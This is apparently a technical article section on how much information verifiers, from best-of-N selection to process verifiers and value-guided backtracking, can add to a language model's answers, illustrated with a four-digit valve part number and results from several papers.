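Here $H(A \mid G, X)$ is how many bits about the answer someone would still lack after reading the weights and the prompt with unlimited computing power. $H(A \mid G, X, Y)$ is how many they would still lack after also seeing the output. The difference is the amount of information about the answer that came from elsewhere. Random sampling adds none, because the random draws that pick the tokens are independent of the right answer.

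These quantities make sense only if the answer could have been different. The valve example meets this condition because the manufacturer drew the number at random, so we can imagine repeating the procedure with a new number each time. Australia's capital was not drawn at random, so applying the test to it requires deciding which cities count as alternatives and how likely each one was, and the result is only as exact as those choices.

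Without a verifier, the typist scores zero, because the keystrokes would have the same probabilities whichever city was the capital and so carry no information about it. With the atlas-reading verifier, the score is above zero, and all the information comes from the atlas. The part-number generator works like the typist, but it has ten keys and stops after four keystrokes.

#### Verifiers made from the generator's own weights

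If the generator also acts as the verifier, using the same weights and no outside source, the output depends only on the weights, the prompt and random sampling. The test then gives exactly zero because of the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which states that processing data cannot add information about something outside the data.

The output can still improve, which seems paradoxical. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that the gain is computational, because finding a model's most probable complete answer can be extremely hard, while computing the probability of a given answer is easy. In an experiment with seven models and six tasks, they drew 50 answers per question and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This often did better than greedy decoding, which can miss the most probable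 complete answer.

The reweighting formula shows what such a verifier does. If the reward is $\log p(y \mid x)$, the formula gives

$$q^*(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{\log p(y \mid x)/\beta} = p(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

The system raises each probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $\beta = 1/3$ the power is four, so a model that gives Canberra 70 per cent, Sydney 25 and Melbourne 5 would answer Canberra 98 per cent of the time. If the probabilities for Canberra and Sydney were swapped, it would answer Sydney 98 per cent of the time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) samples from such a power distribution, with no extra training or outside signal, and reports reasoning performance comparable to that of a leading reinforcement learning method.

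None of this helps with the valve, because all 10,000 numbers start with the same probability, and equal probabilities raised to the same power stay equal.

Even a large gain in accuracy doesn't show that a verifier added knowledge. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained both on the same set of responses to synthetic arithmetic problems and assigned the rewards at random. The later checkpoint started at 13.5 per cent accuracy and gained 13.7 percentage points on average over 16 runs. The earlier one started at 2.5 per cent and gained 2.9 points. The rewards were the same for both checkpoints and contained no information about which answers were right, so the difference in gains must come from the models themselves.

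#### Answers that follow from the question

Mao and colleagues also identify a case in which the test always gives zero. If a question fully determines its answer, as in most of mathematics, then $H(A \mid X) = 0$. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the answer from the question alone, so a verifier has no information to add. By this test, a verifier that helps a generator find the factors of a number adds no information, even if the generator would never have found them alone.

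This result is correct, but it leaves out something useful that the verifier did. To account for this, Mao and colleagues distinguish information in the ordinary sense from information that a limited predictor can use. "4827" and "3 × 1609" contain the same information about the number's factors, but someone who can't divide can use only the second. Computation can increase usable information without adding information in the ordinary sense.

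#### A verifier that holds the part number

For the valve, $H(A \mid G, X)$ is the full 13.3 bits, and a system that always outputs 4827 scores all 13.3 on the test. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time and otherwise outputs a random wrong number scores 13.1 bits.

These figures are the same whether the verifier rejects wrong numbers until the right one comes up or writes the right number in a comment. The two methods differ in how many candidates they need, because a single choice among $N$ finished answers carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits.

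The test measures information, not accuracy. If a faulty verifier always accepted the correct number plus one, the system would answer 4828 instead of 4827. Anyone who understood the fault could subtract one to recover the part number, so the output would still carry 13.3 bits. An experimenter therefore has to check accuracy as well.

A second limitation is that the test does not count facts the verifier supplies if the generator's weights already contain them. Suppose the generator had read the parts list in training and its weights contained the number in a form it could never express. The verifier could look up its own copy and steer the output to 4827 as before, but the test would give zero because the number was already in the weights. To attribute all 13.3 bits to the verifier, one has to be sure that the generator never encountered the number.

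## What choosing among finished answers can add

In best-of-N, the verifier affects the output only by choosing among the N finished answers. Each choice can add new information to the output, but only a little.

### The capacity of one choice

Choosing one of $N$ answers conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information from the verifier. Mao and colleagues prove this limit for a researcher who picks one of several training runs, and the same proof applies to sampled answers. Let $V$ be the verifier's information, such as the valve's number in the register. Let $C$ be the list of candidates, $K$ the position of the returned answer in that list, and $C_K$ the answer itself.

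1. Someone who has the list learns no more from the returned answer than from its position, because the list and the position together determine the answer.
2. The position can't reveal more about the verifier's information than the position's own entropy, which measures how uncertain it was beforehand.
3. A position with N possible values has an entropy of at most $\log_2 N$ bits, and it reaches that maximum only if all N positions are equally likely.

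In symbols:

$$I(V; C_K \mid C) \;\le\; I(V; K \mid C) \;\le\; H(K \mid C) \;\le\; \log_2 N$$

The generator wrote the answers alone, so the verifier can add information only by choosing among them. Choosing one of 16 answers conveys at most four bits, but specifying the valve's number takes 13.3 bits.

The limit applies to each choice separately, so a system that answers 1,000 questions by choosing among 16 candidates for each could pass on up to 4,000 bits. It holds only if the system reveals nothing but the chosen answer. If the system also printed the verifier's scores, they could carry more information.

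Mao and colleagues warn that limiting the information a verifier supplies does not limit improvement, since one bit can be enough to separate a perfect candidate from a poor one. Suppose a generator writes two attempts at a 50-question exam, one entirely right and one entirely wrong. A single bit from the verifier raises the expected score from 50 to 100 per cent, yet the generator wrote all 50 right answers. A large gain from a small N therefore suggests elicitation of knowledge the generator already had when answers are long, but on a yes-or-no question the verifier may have supplied the missing fact, because one bit can convey the whole answer.

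A related and well-known formula gives the distance that best-of-N moves the output from the generator's own distribution. Take an answer $y$, and let $u$ be the probability that a fresh sample scores lower than $y$. For $y$ to win, the other $N-1$ samples must all score lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the N samples could be the winner, so best-of-N multiplies the probability of $y$ by $N u^{N-1}$. If there are very many possible answers and no two have the same score, averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives the KL divergence:

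$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du \;=\; \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Ties between scores make the divergence smaller. For N = 16 the formula gives 1.84 nats, or 2.6 bits, which is less than the four bits of the first limit. The two differ because someone who sees only the returned answer doesn't know which candidates it beat. The difference never exceeds one nat, so when N is large, both formulas grow by about one bit each time N doubles.

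### The part number by best-of-N

The chance that 4827 is among N samples is $1-(1-1/10{,}000)^N$. With 16 samples it is 0.16 per cent. With 10,000 it is only 63 per cent, because random draws repeat some numbers and miss others. The table is for a verifier that accepts only 4827 and a system that returns a random candidate when the verifier rejects every candidate.

| Samples | Limit on one choice | Chance that 4827 is a candidate | Information the output carries |
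|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.0 bits | 0.16% | 0.004 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 9.5% | 0.8 bits |
| 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 63% | 7.5 bits |
| 46,000 | 15.5 bits | 99% | 13.1 bits |

With 16 samples, the output carries far less information than the limit allows, because in 99.84 per cent of runs the verifier rejects every candidate and the system picks one at random. That pick is almost unrelated to the valve. A graded score would convey more. If the verifier scored each number by its closeness to 4827, best-of-16 would return a number about 300 away on average, and this output would carry about 2.6 bits. It would still be exactly right in only 0.16 per cent of runs.

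Choosing among finished answers can add an arbitrary fact, but each additional missing bit doubles the number of samples needed. A nine-digit serial number would need about a billion samples for the same 63 per cent chance. When an answer must contain several facts, the numbers of samples needed for each multiply, so an answer with two four-digit part numbers is right only once in 100 million samples. The method needs few samples only when the generator can already narrow the answer to a few candidates. If it can narrow the novelist's husband to 16 equally likely painters, 16 samples include the right one 64 per cent of the time.

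### The sampling ceiling

A method that only chooses among finished answers can score no higher than the share of questions with at least one right sample. If $p$ is the chance that a single sample is right on a given question, this ceiling is the average of $1-(1-p)^N$ over all the questions. A perfect verifier reaches the ceiling, which applies even to hidden facts that the generator's internal states rank first. This is why *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* argues that choosing after generation cannot help when the generator rarely writes a correct solution.

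The ceiling often rises quickly with the first samples and then slowly. Suppose the generator's chance $p$ of answering correctly in one sample is one half on half the questions, which concern unreliable facts, and one in 10,000 on the rest, which concern absent facts. A single sample is right on 25 per cent of the questions. Selecting with a perfect verifier would raise the score to 50.1 per cent with 16 samples, but only to 54.8 per cent with 1,000. The early gain comes from facts the generator partly held, and the later gain comes from lucky guesses, which are useful only because the verifier has the information to recognise them.

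A high ceiling can come from guessing, so it doesn't show that the generator has the knowledge to answer. On a multiple-choice question with five options, 25 blind guesses include the right one 99.6 per cent of the time. A perfect verifier would therefore bring a generator with no relevant knowledge close to full marks, but all the information would come from the verifier.

### Rare right answers and imperfect verifiers

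These ceilings require a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. A million samples from the part-number generator would contain about 100 right answers and 999,900 wrong ones. The verifier would accept the 100 right answers and about 9,999 wrong ones, so only about 1 per cent of the accepted answers would be right.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a theoretical work on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, gives the general rule. Let $\beta$ be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and $\alpha$ the share of wrong ones. If the verifier's errors are independent of the generator's, then

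$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\ \text{among accepted answers} \;=\; \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

For the valve, odds of 1 to 9,999 times a factor of 100 give roughly 1 to 100.

This rule doesn't include N because drawing more samples increases right answers and false acceptances in the same proportion, which leaves the odds unchanged. With 10,000 samples, a perfect verifier would return 4827 in 63 per cent of runs, while this one would return it in about 1 per cent. A system that stopped at the first accepted answer would stop after 99 samples on average, nearly always with a wrong number.

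The same verifier works very well on a fact the generator recalls unreliably. If the generator answers Canberra half the time, 99 per cent of the accepted answers are right. An imperfect verifier is therefore much better at eliciting facts the generator sometimes recalls than at injecting facts it lacks. Anyone who tests a verifier only on questions the generator often gets right will overestimate its value for injection.

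For 99 per cent of accepted part numbers to be right, the verifier could accept only about one in a million of the wrong numbers it checks. This is the same factor, about 990,000, by which the reweighting formula had to multiply the weight of 4827. A program that compares each candidate with the register can meet this standard, because 4828 doesn't match. A trained model that judges whether a number looks right almost certainly can't.

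Aksu shows that checking a right answer raises the log odds that it is right by an expected amount equal to the KL divergence between the distributions of the verifier's verdicts on right and wrong answers. For a verifier that accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones, this is $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits. Reaching even odds on the valve number takes 13.3 bits, so an accepted number is still about 6.6 bits short.

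Several imperfect verifiers can be enough together if their errors are independent. Three verifiers with a factor of 100 each would multiply the odds that a number is right by a million, and 99 per cent of the numbers that passed all three would be right. But independence is a demanding condition. Aksu proves that checks which all rely on the same evidence can't together beat the best single decision based on that evidence. If three verifiers contain only the fact that the number begins with 4, they all accept the same 1,000 numbers, so the second and third add nothing. Four verifiers that each contain the digit in a different position would identify the number completely.

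The verifier's errors may also not be independent of the generator's. If a wrong answer is common on the web, a generator and a verifier trained on similar text may both favour it. Testing the verifier on random wrong answers would then underestimate how often it accepts the generator's errors.

### Measured gains from trained verifiers

On factual questions, the classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained fell far short of the sampling ceiling. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* reports a broader test on reasoning tasks. The generator was a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the verifier was a related model with 7 billion. One method, weighted voting, adds up the verifier's scores for all samples with the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and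 logic.

| Method | 1 sample | 5 samples | 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 47.9% | – | – |
| Majority vote, no verifier | – | 53.0% | 56.2% |
| Vote weighted by the verifier | – | 54.5% | 59.4% |

With 25 samples, weighted voting with the verifier gained 11.5 percentage points over a single answer. A plain vote, which uses no outside information, gained 8.3 points. By the paper's estimate, five samples with the verifier took slightly more computation than 25 samples with a plain vote, and they scored lower.

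The benefit depended on the subject. On competition mathematics from OlympiadBench, the verifier added 4.9 points to the plain vote with 25 samples. On logic puzzles, it added 0.2 points with 25 samples and lowered the score from 54.6 to 51.4 per cent with five, though the set had only 100 puzzles. The verifier was trained only on mathematics, which probably explains the difference.

Most of these answers follow from the question by reasoning, so the gains don't show that the verifier supplied missing facts. Weighted voting is also poorly suited to supplying them. It protects against a single wrong answer that the verifier scores too high, but it favours answers the generator produces often. If a wrong answer accounts for 760 of 1,000 samples and scores 0.01 each time, its total is 7.6. It therefore beats a right answer that appears once with a perfect score of 1, which best-of-N would have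 returned.

### Extra computation on questions of fact

Best-of-N uses more computation than a single answer, so some of its gains could come from the computation and not from the verifier. Zhao and colleagues tested how much computation alone can do on questions of fact. They gave 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, increasing amounts of reasoning without access to any outside source. (Newer models have since replaced most of them.)

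The questions came from three benchmarks. The 800 from SimpleQA are about isolated facts, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. The 600 from FACTS Parametric resemble ordinary search queries, and the 824 from FRAMES require the model to combine several facts. The researchers told most of the models to answer only when sure, and another model marked each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

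For most models, more reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. The model o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy was almost the same on all three benchmarks. On FRAMES, GPT-5 improved by a few percentage points from low to medium effort and did not improve further at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro improved by over 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smaller budget had cut their reasoning short.

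Longer reasoning often increased errors. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 percentage points. For gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, it rose by 25 points, mostly because longer reasoning made the model guess more often. Of its new errors, 95 per cent were on questions it had declined to answer at low reasoning effort.

Some reasoning is still much better than none. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to low increased its accuracy on SimpleQA from 20.1 to 41.4 per cent and reduced its wrong answers. Since the model had no outside source, the additional right answers must have come from its weights, apart from any lucky guesses.

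Zhao and colleagues also took a majority vote over up to 15 samples from each of five models, which is close to best-of-N without the verifier. On SimpleQA, accuracy stayed flat for o3-mini and rose by about 1 point for GPT-5 mini and by 4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest gain. All five models gave fewer wrong answers, mostly because the vote replaced them with "I don't know". When voting removed an error by Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, it produced the right answer only 3.3 per cent of the time.

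### The theorem and the premise it needs

The same study includes a proof that computation alone cannot supply an arbitrary fact. The proof assumes that the right answer $A$ is equally likely to be any of $m$ candidates and is independent of the answers to other questions. A procedure may query a fixed model any number of times, choose each query based on earlier replies, inspect the model's token probabilities, and combine everything into an output.

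With $G$ for the model's weights, $X$ for the prompt, $T$ for the full record of queries and replies, and $Y$ for the output, the theorem is

$$I(A; Y \mid X) \;\le\; I(A; T \mid X) \;\le\; I(A; G \mid X)$$

The proof goes through the record one round at a time. The procedure chooses each query from the prompt and the earlier replies, and the model draws each reply from a distribution determined by its weights and the query. Once the weights are known, neither the query nor the reply in any round depends further on the right answer, so the whole record does not either. The procedure computes its output from the record, so by the data-processing inequality the output cannot carry more information about the right answer than the weights do.

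A corollary turns the limit on information into a limit on accuracy. With information in bits,

$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I(A; G \mid X) + 1}{\log_2 m}$$

For the valve, the generator's information is zero and $m$ is 10,000, so any such procedure must be wrong at least 92.5 per cent of the time. This bound is loose, since the true error rate is 99.99 per cent.

The theorem may not fully explain the benchmark results, because it caps accuracy according to the information in the weights, and the study did not measure how much information each model held about each question. Accuracy could have stayed flat because the facts were absent, or because they were present and longer reasoning failed to retrieve them. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts they tested, so failed retrieval is a plausible explanation for some of the errors. Real questions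 also seldom have equally likely answers. Zhao and colleagues extend the theorem to unequal odds, where a procedure can score well just by guessing the most common answer.

An outside verifier removes the premise that every reply comes from the model alone. Its verdicts depend on the right answer through a route that bypasses the weights. As Zhao and colleagues note, the ceiling then becomes $I(A; G, V \mid X)$, the information in the model and the outside source together. For the valve it rises from zero to 13.3 bits. Combining the theorem with the limit on one choice gives a second ceiling for best-of-N:

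$$I(A; Y \mid X) \;\le\; I(A; G \mid X) + \log_2 N$$

Using a different model as the verifier can raise the ceiling only if that model has information about the particular answer. If neither model's training data contained the register, the two together still have zero bits of information about the number.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with and without a search tool on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. With the tool, extra computation raised accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 per cent and cut wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0 per cent. A search tool isn't limited to $\log_2 N$ bits, because it adds text to the model's prompt. One retrieved line could supply the valve's number, whereas best-of-N would need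 about 46,000 samples for a 99 per cent chance of finding it.

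## What checking partial answers can add

Best-of-N needs about 46,000 samples to find the valve's four-digit number reliably, because one wrong digit makes a whole candidate useless. A process verifier can reject a wrong digit as soon as the generator writes it, so the system keeps the digits that are already right and searches at most ten options for each position instead of 10,000 whole numbers.

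### Rejecting one token at a time

Botta and colleagues use a simple case to compare rejecting whole answers with token-by-token rejection, in which the generator replaces each rejected token before moving on. The generator writes $D$ binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the only acceptable answer is $D$ zeros. The process verifier is perfect, so it accepts only zeros.

A whole answer takes $D$ calls to the generator, one per digit, and is right with probability $1/2^D$. Finding a right answer therefore takes $2^D$ attempts on average, or $D \times 2^D$ calls. With token-by-token rejection, each proposed digit is right half the time, so each position takes two calls on average and the whole string takes $2D$ calls.

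| Length of the string | Average calls, rejecting whole answers | Average calls, rejecting token by token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 8 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 20 |
| 20 | 21 million | 40 |
| 40 | 44 trillion | 80 |

The part number works the same way, with ten possible digits at each position instead of two. Rejecting whole numbers takes an average of 10,000 attempts of four digits each, or 40,000 calls, while token-by-token rejection takes an average of 40. A run could take more than 40 because random proposals can repeat. Botta and colleagues point out that a system can avoid repeats by using the verifier to check each possible next token in vocabulary order. That takes at most 40 digit checks for the valve. For a nine-digit serial number, it takes at most 90, while best-of-N would need about a billion samples.

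### Coverage of whole answers and of steps

Rohatgi and colleagues explain the gap between the two methods with a quantity called coverage, which measures how far a system must raise the probability of a wanted output above what the generator gives it. Let $p$ be the generator's distribution, $q^*$ the distribution the system aims for, and $y$ an answer with $H$ steps, where a step can be a token or a longer piece of text. Coverage for whole answers and for single steps is then

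$$C_{\text{answer}} = \max_{y} \frac{q^*(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}, \qquad C_{\text{step}} = \max_{h,\,y_{1:h}} \frac{q^*(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})}{p(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})}$$

For the valve, $q^*$ gives 4827 a probability of 1. The generator gives the whole number a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each correct digit a probability of 1 in 10, so $C_{\text{answer}}$ is 10,000 and $C_{\text{step}}$ is 10. Rejecting whole answers takes computation proportional to $C_{\text{answer}}$, while checking steps with a perfect process verifier takes computation roughly proportional to $H \times C_{\text{step}}$.

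The step figure $C_{\text{step}}$ is never larger than the whole-answer figure $C_{\text{answer}}$, and it can be far smaller because the ratios for successive steps multiply. Rohatgi and colleagues note that $C_{\text{step}}$ can be at most 2 even when $C_{\text{answer}}$ is at least $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With 100 steps, $2^H$ is about $10^{30}$.

The number of proposals saved depends on how the improbability is spread across tokens. Suppose the generator names the French painter who married the obscure novelist with a probability of one in a million. If the name has six tokens, each with a probability of one in ten, a process verifier finds it after about 60 proposals. If the first token has a probability of one in a million and the rest follow automatically, $C_{\text{step}}$ is also a million, and checking partial answers saves almost nothing. Process verifiers therefore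 help much more with long strings of individually plausible tokens, like serial numbers, than with names whose first token is very unlikely.

### Capacity at equal cost

A choice among $N$ finished answers carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, but a process verifier can make a choice at every step. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the system can afford to generate 80. It could write four complete solutions and let an outcome verifier choose one, which conveys at most two bits. Or it could write four candidates for the first step, keep one, write four candidates for the second, and so on. This also generates 80 steps, but the verifier now makes 20 choices of two bits each, for a total of up to 40 bits. With $k$ candidates at each of $H$ steps, the limits are

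$$\log_2 k \ \text{ for one choice among finished answers}, \qquad H \log_2 k \ \text{ for a choice at every step}$$

Two bits are too few to identify even the first digit of the part number, while 40 bits are three times what the whole number needs. The comparison counts only the text the generator writes, not the work of scoring it. A process verifier has to score 80 partial solutions instead of four finished ones, which can take a lot of compute if the verifier is a large model.

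These limits are upper bounds. A verifier can add less, because choosing between two equally correct wordings of a step uses up a bit without conveying anything about the answer. But a small number of candidates per step doesn't show that the verifier added little. Having only four candidates keeps the verifier from adding much information in best-of-N, where it chooses once, but not when it chooses among four at every step.

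### Where the answer comes from

A perfect process verifier for the valve has to accept 4 as the first digit and reject the other nine, then accept 48 and reject the other nine continuations, and so on. Anyone with access to it could find the number without a language model by trying digits one position at a time. The generator contributes only the four-digit format, and the verifier supplies all 13.3 bits needed to identify the number.

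The generator contributes more when the output is longer. Suppose a customer wants a letter ordering the valve, and the verifier rejects a prefix only if it contradicts the register. The verifier then determines four digits, and the generator determines everything else, including the greeting, grammar and layout. The letter still contains a fact injected by the verifier.

For derivable conclusions, the verifier may contribute computation instead of facts. Botta and colleagues use the knapsack problem, which asks for a selection from a list of weights that adds up to a given total. Checking a finished selection only requires adding up its weights, but no known method finds a selection quickly in every case. Their generator tosses a fair coin for each weight to decide whether to include it. With a perfect process verifier, it would need at most two tosses per weight on average. But the verifier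 would have to decide whether each partial selection can still reach the total, which is itself a knapsack problem, so it would do all the hard computation. The information test still gives zero, as it does for any derivable conclusion.

Practical systems usually divide the work more evenly. The generator proposes a step in a proof, and the verifier checks whether it follows from the earlier steps, which is much easier than predicting whether the whole proof will succeed. The valve example doesn't allow this kind of local check, because the only thing wrong with 5 as a first digit is that the register lists 4.

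The usual way of training process verifiers also makes them better suited to derivable conclusions than to arbitrary facts. Rohatgi and colleagues note that a perfect verifier's scores are typically intractable to compute, so developers train an approximation. They take many partial answers, let the generator finish each one, and train a model to predict how well the finished answers do. From old mathematics problems, a model can learn to recognise promising partial solutions to new ones. For the valve, the generator would have to write about 10,000 random numbers before the training data contained a single success, so the developer would have to do the sampling that best-of-N requires in advance. Training on other valves wouldn't help, because their numbers are unrelated. A process verifier can therefore supply an arbitrary fact without that much sampling only if it already has access to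 the fact, for instance through a connection to the register.

#### A verifier that reads the generator's own states

Botta and colleagues also built process verifiers that rely heavily on what the generator already computes. In one experiment, CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter code-writing model, was asked to write eight different tests for a Python function that appends an item to a list. The verifier was a single linear layer that took CodeLlama's internal states as input and predicted whether the text so far contained an error. When it predicted one, the system erased the last four tokens and replaced them with CodeLlama's most probable tokens, up to four times per answer.

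This raised the share of requested tests that were both correct and distinct from 66.0 to 71.4 per cent. The share was 66.3 per cent with a verifier that gave random scores, so rewriting text at random places didn't help. It was 71.9 per cent with a hand-written program that recognised errors exactly, which suggests most of the remaining failures came from the generator. The baseline had a standard error of 4.2 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

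The same method gave clearer results when the generator had to close sequences of brackets correctly. The researchers trained a small language model on such sequences and gave it 10,000 prompts with an unusual mix of brackets. With ordinary sampling, the verifier cut errors from about 462 to 200. With nucleus sampling, which already excludes the least probable tokens, it cut them from 240 to 179.

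The bracket verifier learned from 792 example strings labeled right or wrong. The labels add outside information about what counts as an error, but not the answers to the test prompts. So the experiments are mostly evidence of eliciting knowledge the base model already has, and they show that a very simple verifier can be enough to do this.

### Errors that grow with length

Trained process verifiers make mistakes, but in the valve example a given error rate can do less harm when the verifier checks digits than when it checks whole numbers. Suppose a verifier accepts every right prefix and 1 per cent of wrong ones, and always gives the same verdict on the same prefix. If it checks only whole numbers, about 1 per cent of those it accepts are right. Checking digit by digit leaves just nine wrong digits to reject at each place, so the system picks the right digit about 96 per cent of the time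 and gets all four right about 84 per cent of the time.

A longer answer gives the verifier more chances to fail. At the same 96 per cent per step, a system would get 100 steps in a row right only about 1 per cent of the time. However, a wrong step often becomes apparent soon afterwards. If the system has accepted a wrong first digit, no second digit can be right, and nine times in ten this verifier rejects all ten of them. The system can then recover only if it can erase the first digit.

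Many process verifiers give graded scores instead of accepting or rejecting. The ideal score is the value of a prefix, which is the average weight a finished answer would receive if the generator completed the answer from there. If 4827 has a weight of 1 and every other number a weight of 0, the value of "48" is 1/100, the value of "4" is 1/1,000, and the value of "5" is 0. With exact values $V$, a system can sample from the target distribution one step at a time:

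$$q^*(y_h \mid x, y_{<h}) \;\propto\; p(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})\, V(x, y_{1:h})$$

Accepting and rejecting partial answers can distort the output even when every verdict is correct. Botta and colleagues give the example of random binary strings that must contain at least one zero. Seven three-digit strings qualify, so a fair sampler would produce each with probability 1/7. A perfect process verifier rejects only 111, so the generator can choose freely until it has written 11, after which the next digit must be zero. The string 110 therefore comes up a quarter of the time and each of the others an eighth. This is harmless if any acceptable string will do, but it matters if the output should reflect the probability the generator assigns to each answer.

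#### A small bias in the scores

Rohatgi and colleagues show how small errors in the values can build up. Their generator writes strings of the letters $a$, $b$ and $c$ with equal probability, and any string without a $c$ is acceptable. The verifier's values are exact except for acceptable prefixes ending in $a$, which it overrates by a fraction $\varepsilon$. The system then chooses $a$ with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$ instead of one half.

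With $\varepsilon$ at 10 per cent, that probability is 52.4 per cent. The researchers measure the effect with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Its maximum is 1, and it is about 0.19 for strings of 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. The distance grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it nears its maximum.

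Every generated string is still acceptable, because the verifier gives any prefix containing a c a value of zero. Only the balance between a and b is wrong. On a question with a single right answer, this kind of error doesn't change the output, because a verifier that overrates "4" by 10 per cent still gives the other nine first digits a value of zero.

#### A score that arrives one step late

A delayed score can do more damage. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the verifier gives each prefix the value of the prefix one token shorter. All candidates for the next token then get the same score, so the system samples exactly as the generator would alone.

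For the valve, such a verifier would accept any first digit. If that digit were 5, the verifier would reject every second digit. The verdicts still identify the number, but a system can use them only if it can go back and change the first digit.

### Backtracking as a random walk

Rohatgi and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree. The empty prefix is the root, each prefix branches into its one-step extensions, and the complete answers are the leaves. The algorithm walks around the tree as follows:

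1. Start from the empty prefix.
2. Give the move that erases the last step a weight equal to the verifier's value for the current prefix.
3. Give each possible next step a weight equal to the generator's probability for that step times the verifier's value for the extended prefix.
4. With probability one half, stay put. Otherwise, pick one of the moves at random in proportion to its weight.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times. If the walk has not ended at a complete answer, start again.

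Suppose the walk for the valve has reached "4" and the verifier's values are exact. Erasing the 4 has a weight of 1/1,000. Adding an 8 has a weight of 1/10 times 1/100, which is also 1/1,000, and adding any other digit has a weight of zero. The walk is slow because it is equally likely to go back or forward. With the delayed verifier, if the walk has reached "5", every second digit has a weight of zero, so the walk can only erase the 5.

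The walk avoids the build-up of errors because of a symmetry in the weights. Multiply every weight at a prefix by the generator's probability of having written that prefix, which leaves the odds between the moves unchanged. With $\hat V$ for the verifier's possibly wrong values, the link between a prefix and its extension $y_{1:h}$ then has the same weight in both directions:

$$w = p(y_{1:h} \mid x)\,\hat V(x, y_{1:h})$$

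In the long run, a walk with this property spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete answer has only one link, with weight $p(y \mid x)\hat V(x,y)$. If the verifier scores complete answers exactly, this weight is the reweighting formula for the target distribution. Wrong values for partial answers change how quickly the walk moves through the tree, but not the relative frequencies of complete answers.

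If every value is within a constant factor of the truth, the number of steps in a run grows roughly with $H^2$. Many runs end on an unfinished prefix, so the total computation grows with $H^3$, although a known modification reduces this to $H^2$. Both grow far more slowly than the $2^H$ that rejecting whole answers can require.

The experiments mostly support the theory, though they used small models and short texts. On the a, b and c task with trained verifiers, VGB came closer to the target distribution than step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew with length. On a task designed to produce delayed signals, it found acceptable answers in less time. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote Python tests, VGB matched the target distribution of test lengths better but made no clear difference to the types of test or their variety.

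In another experiment, the same model had to write sentences without the letter e. The step-by-step method rejects any token containing an e, so it can start a phrase that has no natural ending without one. VGB can go back and choose a different phrase, and GPT-4o-mini rated its sentences more coherent. Most of these benefits required more computation. All the tasks concern the form of the output, so they don't test whether VGB can add a fact the model lacks.

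### How accurate the scores must be

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, ask how accurate a process verifier must be for long answers. They mainly study sequential Monte Carlo, a method that extends many partial answers in parallel. After each step, it tends to copy the ones whose scores rose and drop the ones whose scores fell.

The verifier's Bellman error measures its accuracy by comparing the score of a prefix with the average score of its one-step extensions, weighted by the generator's probabilities. If the scores are exact values, the two are always equal. For example, the value of "4" is 1/1,000, and the average value of its ten extensions is $(1/100 + 9 \times 0)/10 = 1/1{,}000$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest relative disagreement anywhere in the tree and $T$ the number of steps.

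In the worst case, any method that relies on samples and scores needs time that grows at least as fast as $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$. When $\varepsilon$ is 10 per cent, this factor is about 575 for 100 steps and $4 \times 10^{27}$ for 1,000 steps. When $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent, it is only about 2 for 100 steps. Zhu and Lu show that if $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, sequential Monte Carlo needs time that grows only as $T^2$. They also prove that plain step-by-step sampling has a total variation distance of at most $2T\varepsilon$ from the target, so it too is reliable only if $\varepsilon$ is well below $1/T$.

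This condition and the one for VGB limit different errors, though this one looks stricter because VGB's allows a constant error however long the answer is. Rohatgi and colleagues compare each value with the true value, while Zhu and Lu compare the values of neighbouring prefixes. Inconsistencies between neighbours can compound, so a verifier with a Bellman error of $\varepsilon$ may be wrong by a factor of up to $(1+\varepsilon)^T$. Keeping $\varepsilon$ near $1/T$ bounds that factor by a constant, and VGB then also runs in polynomial time.

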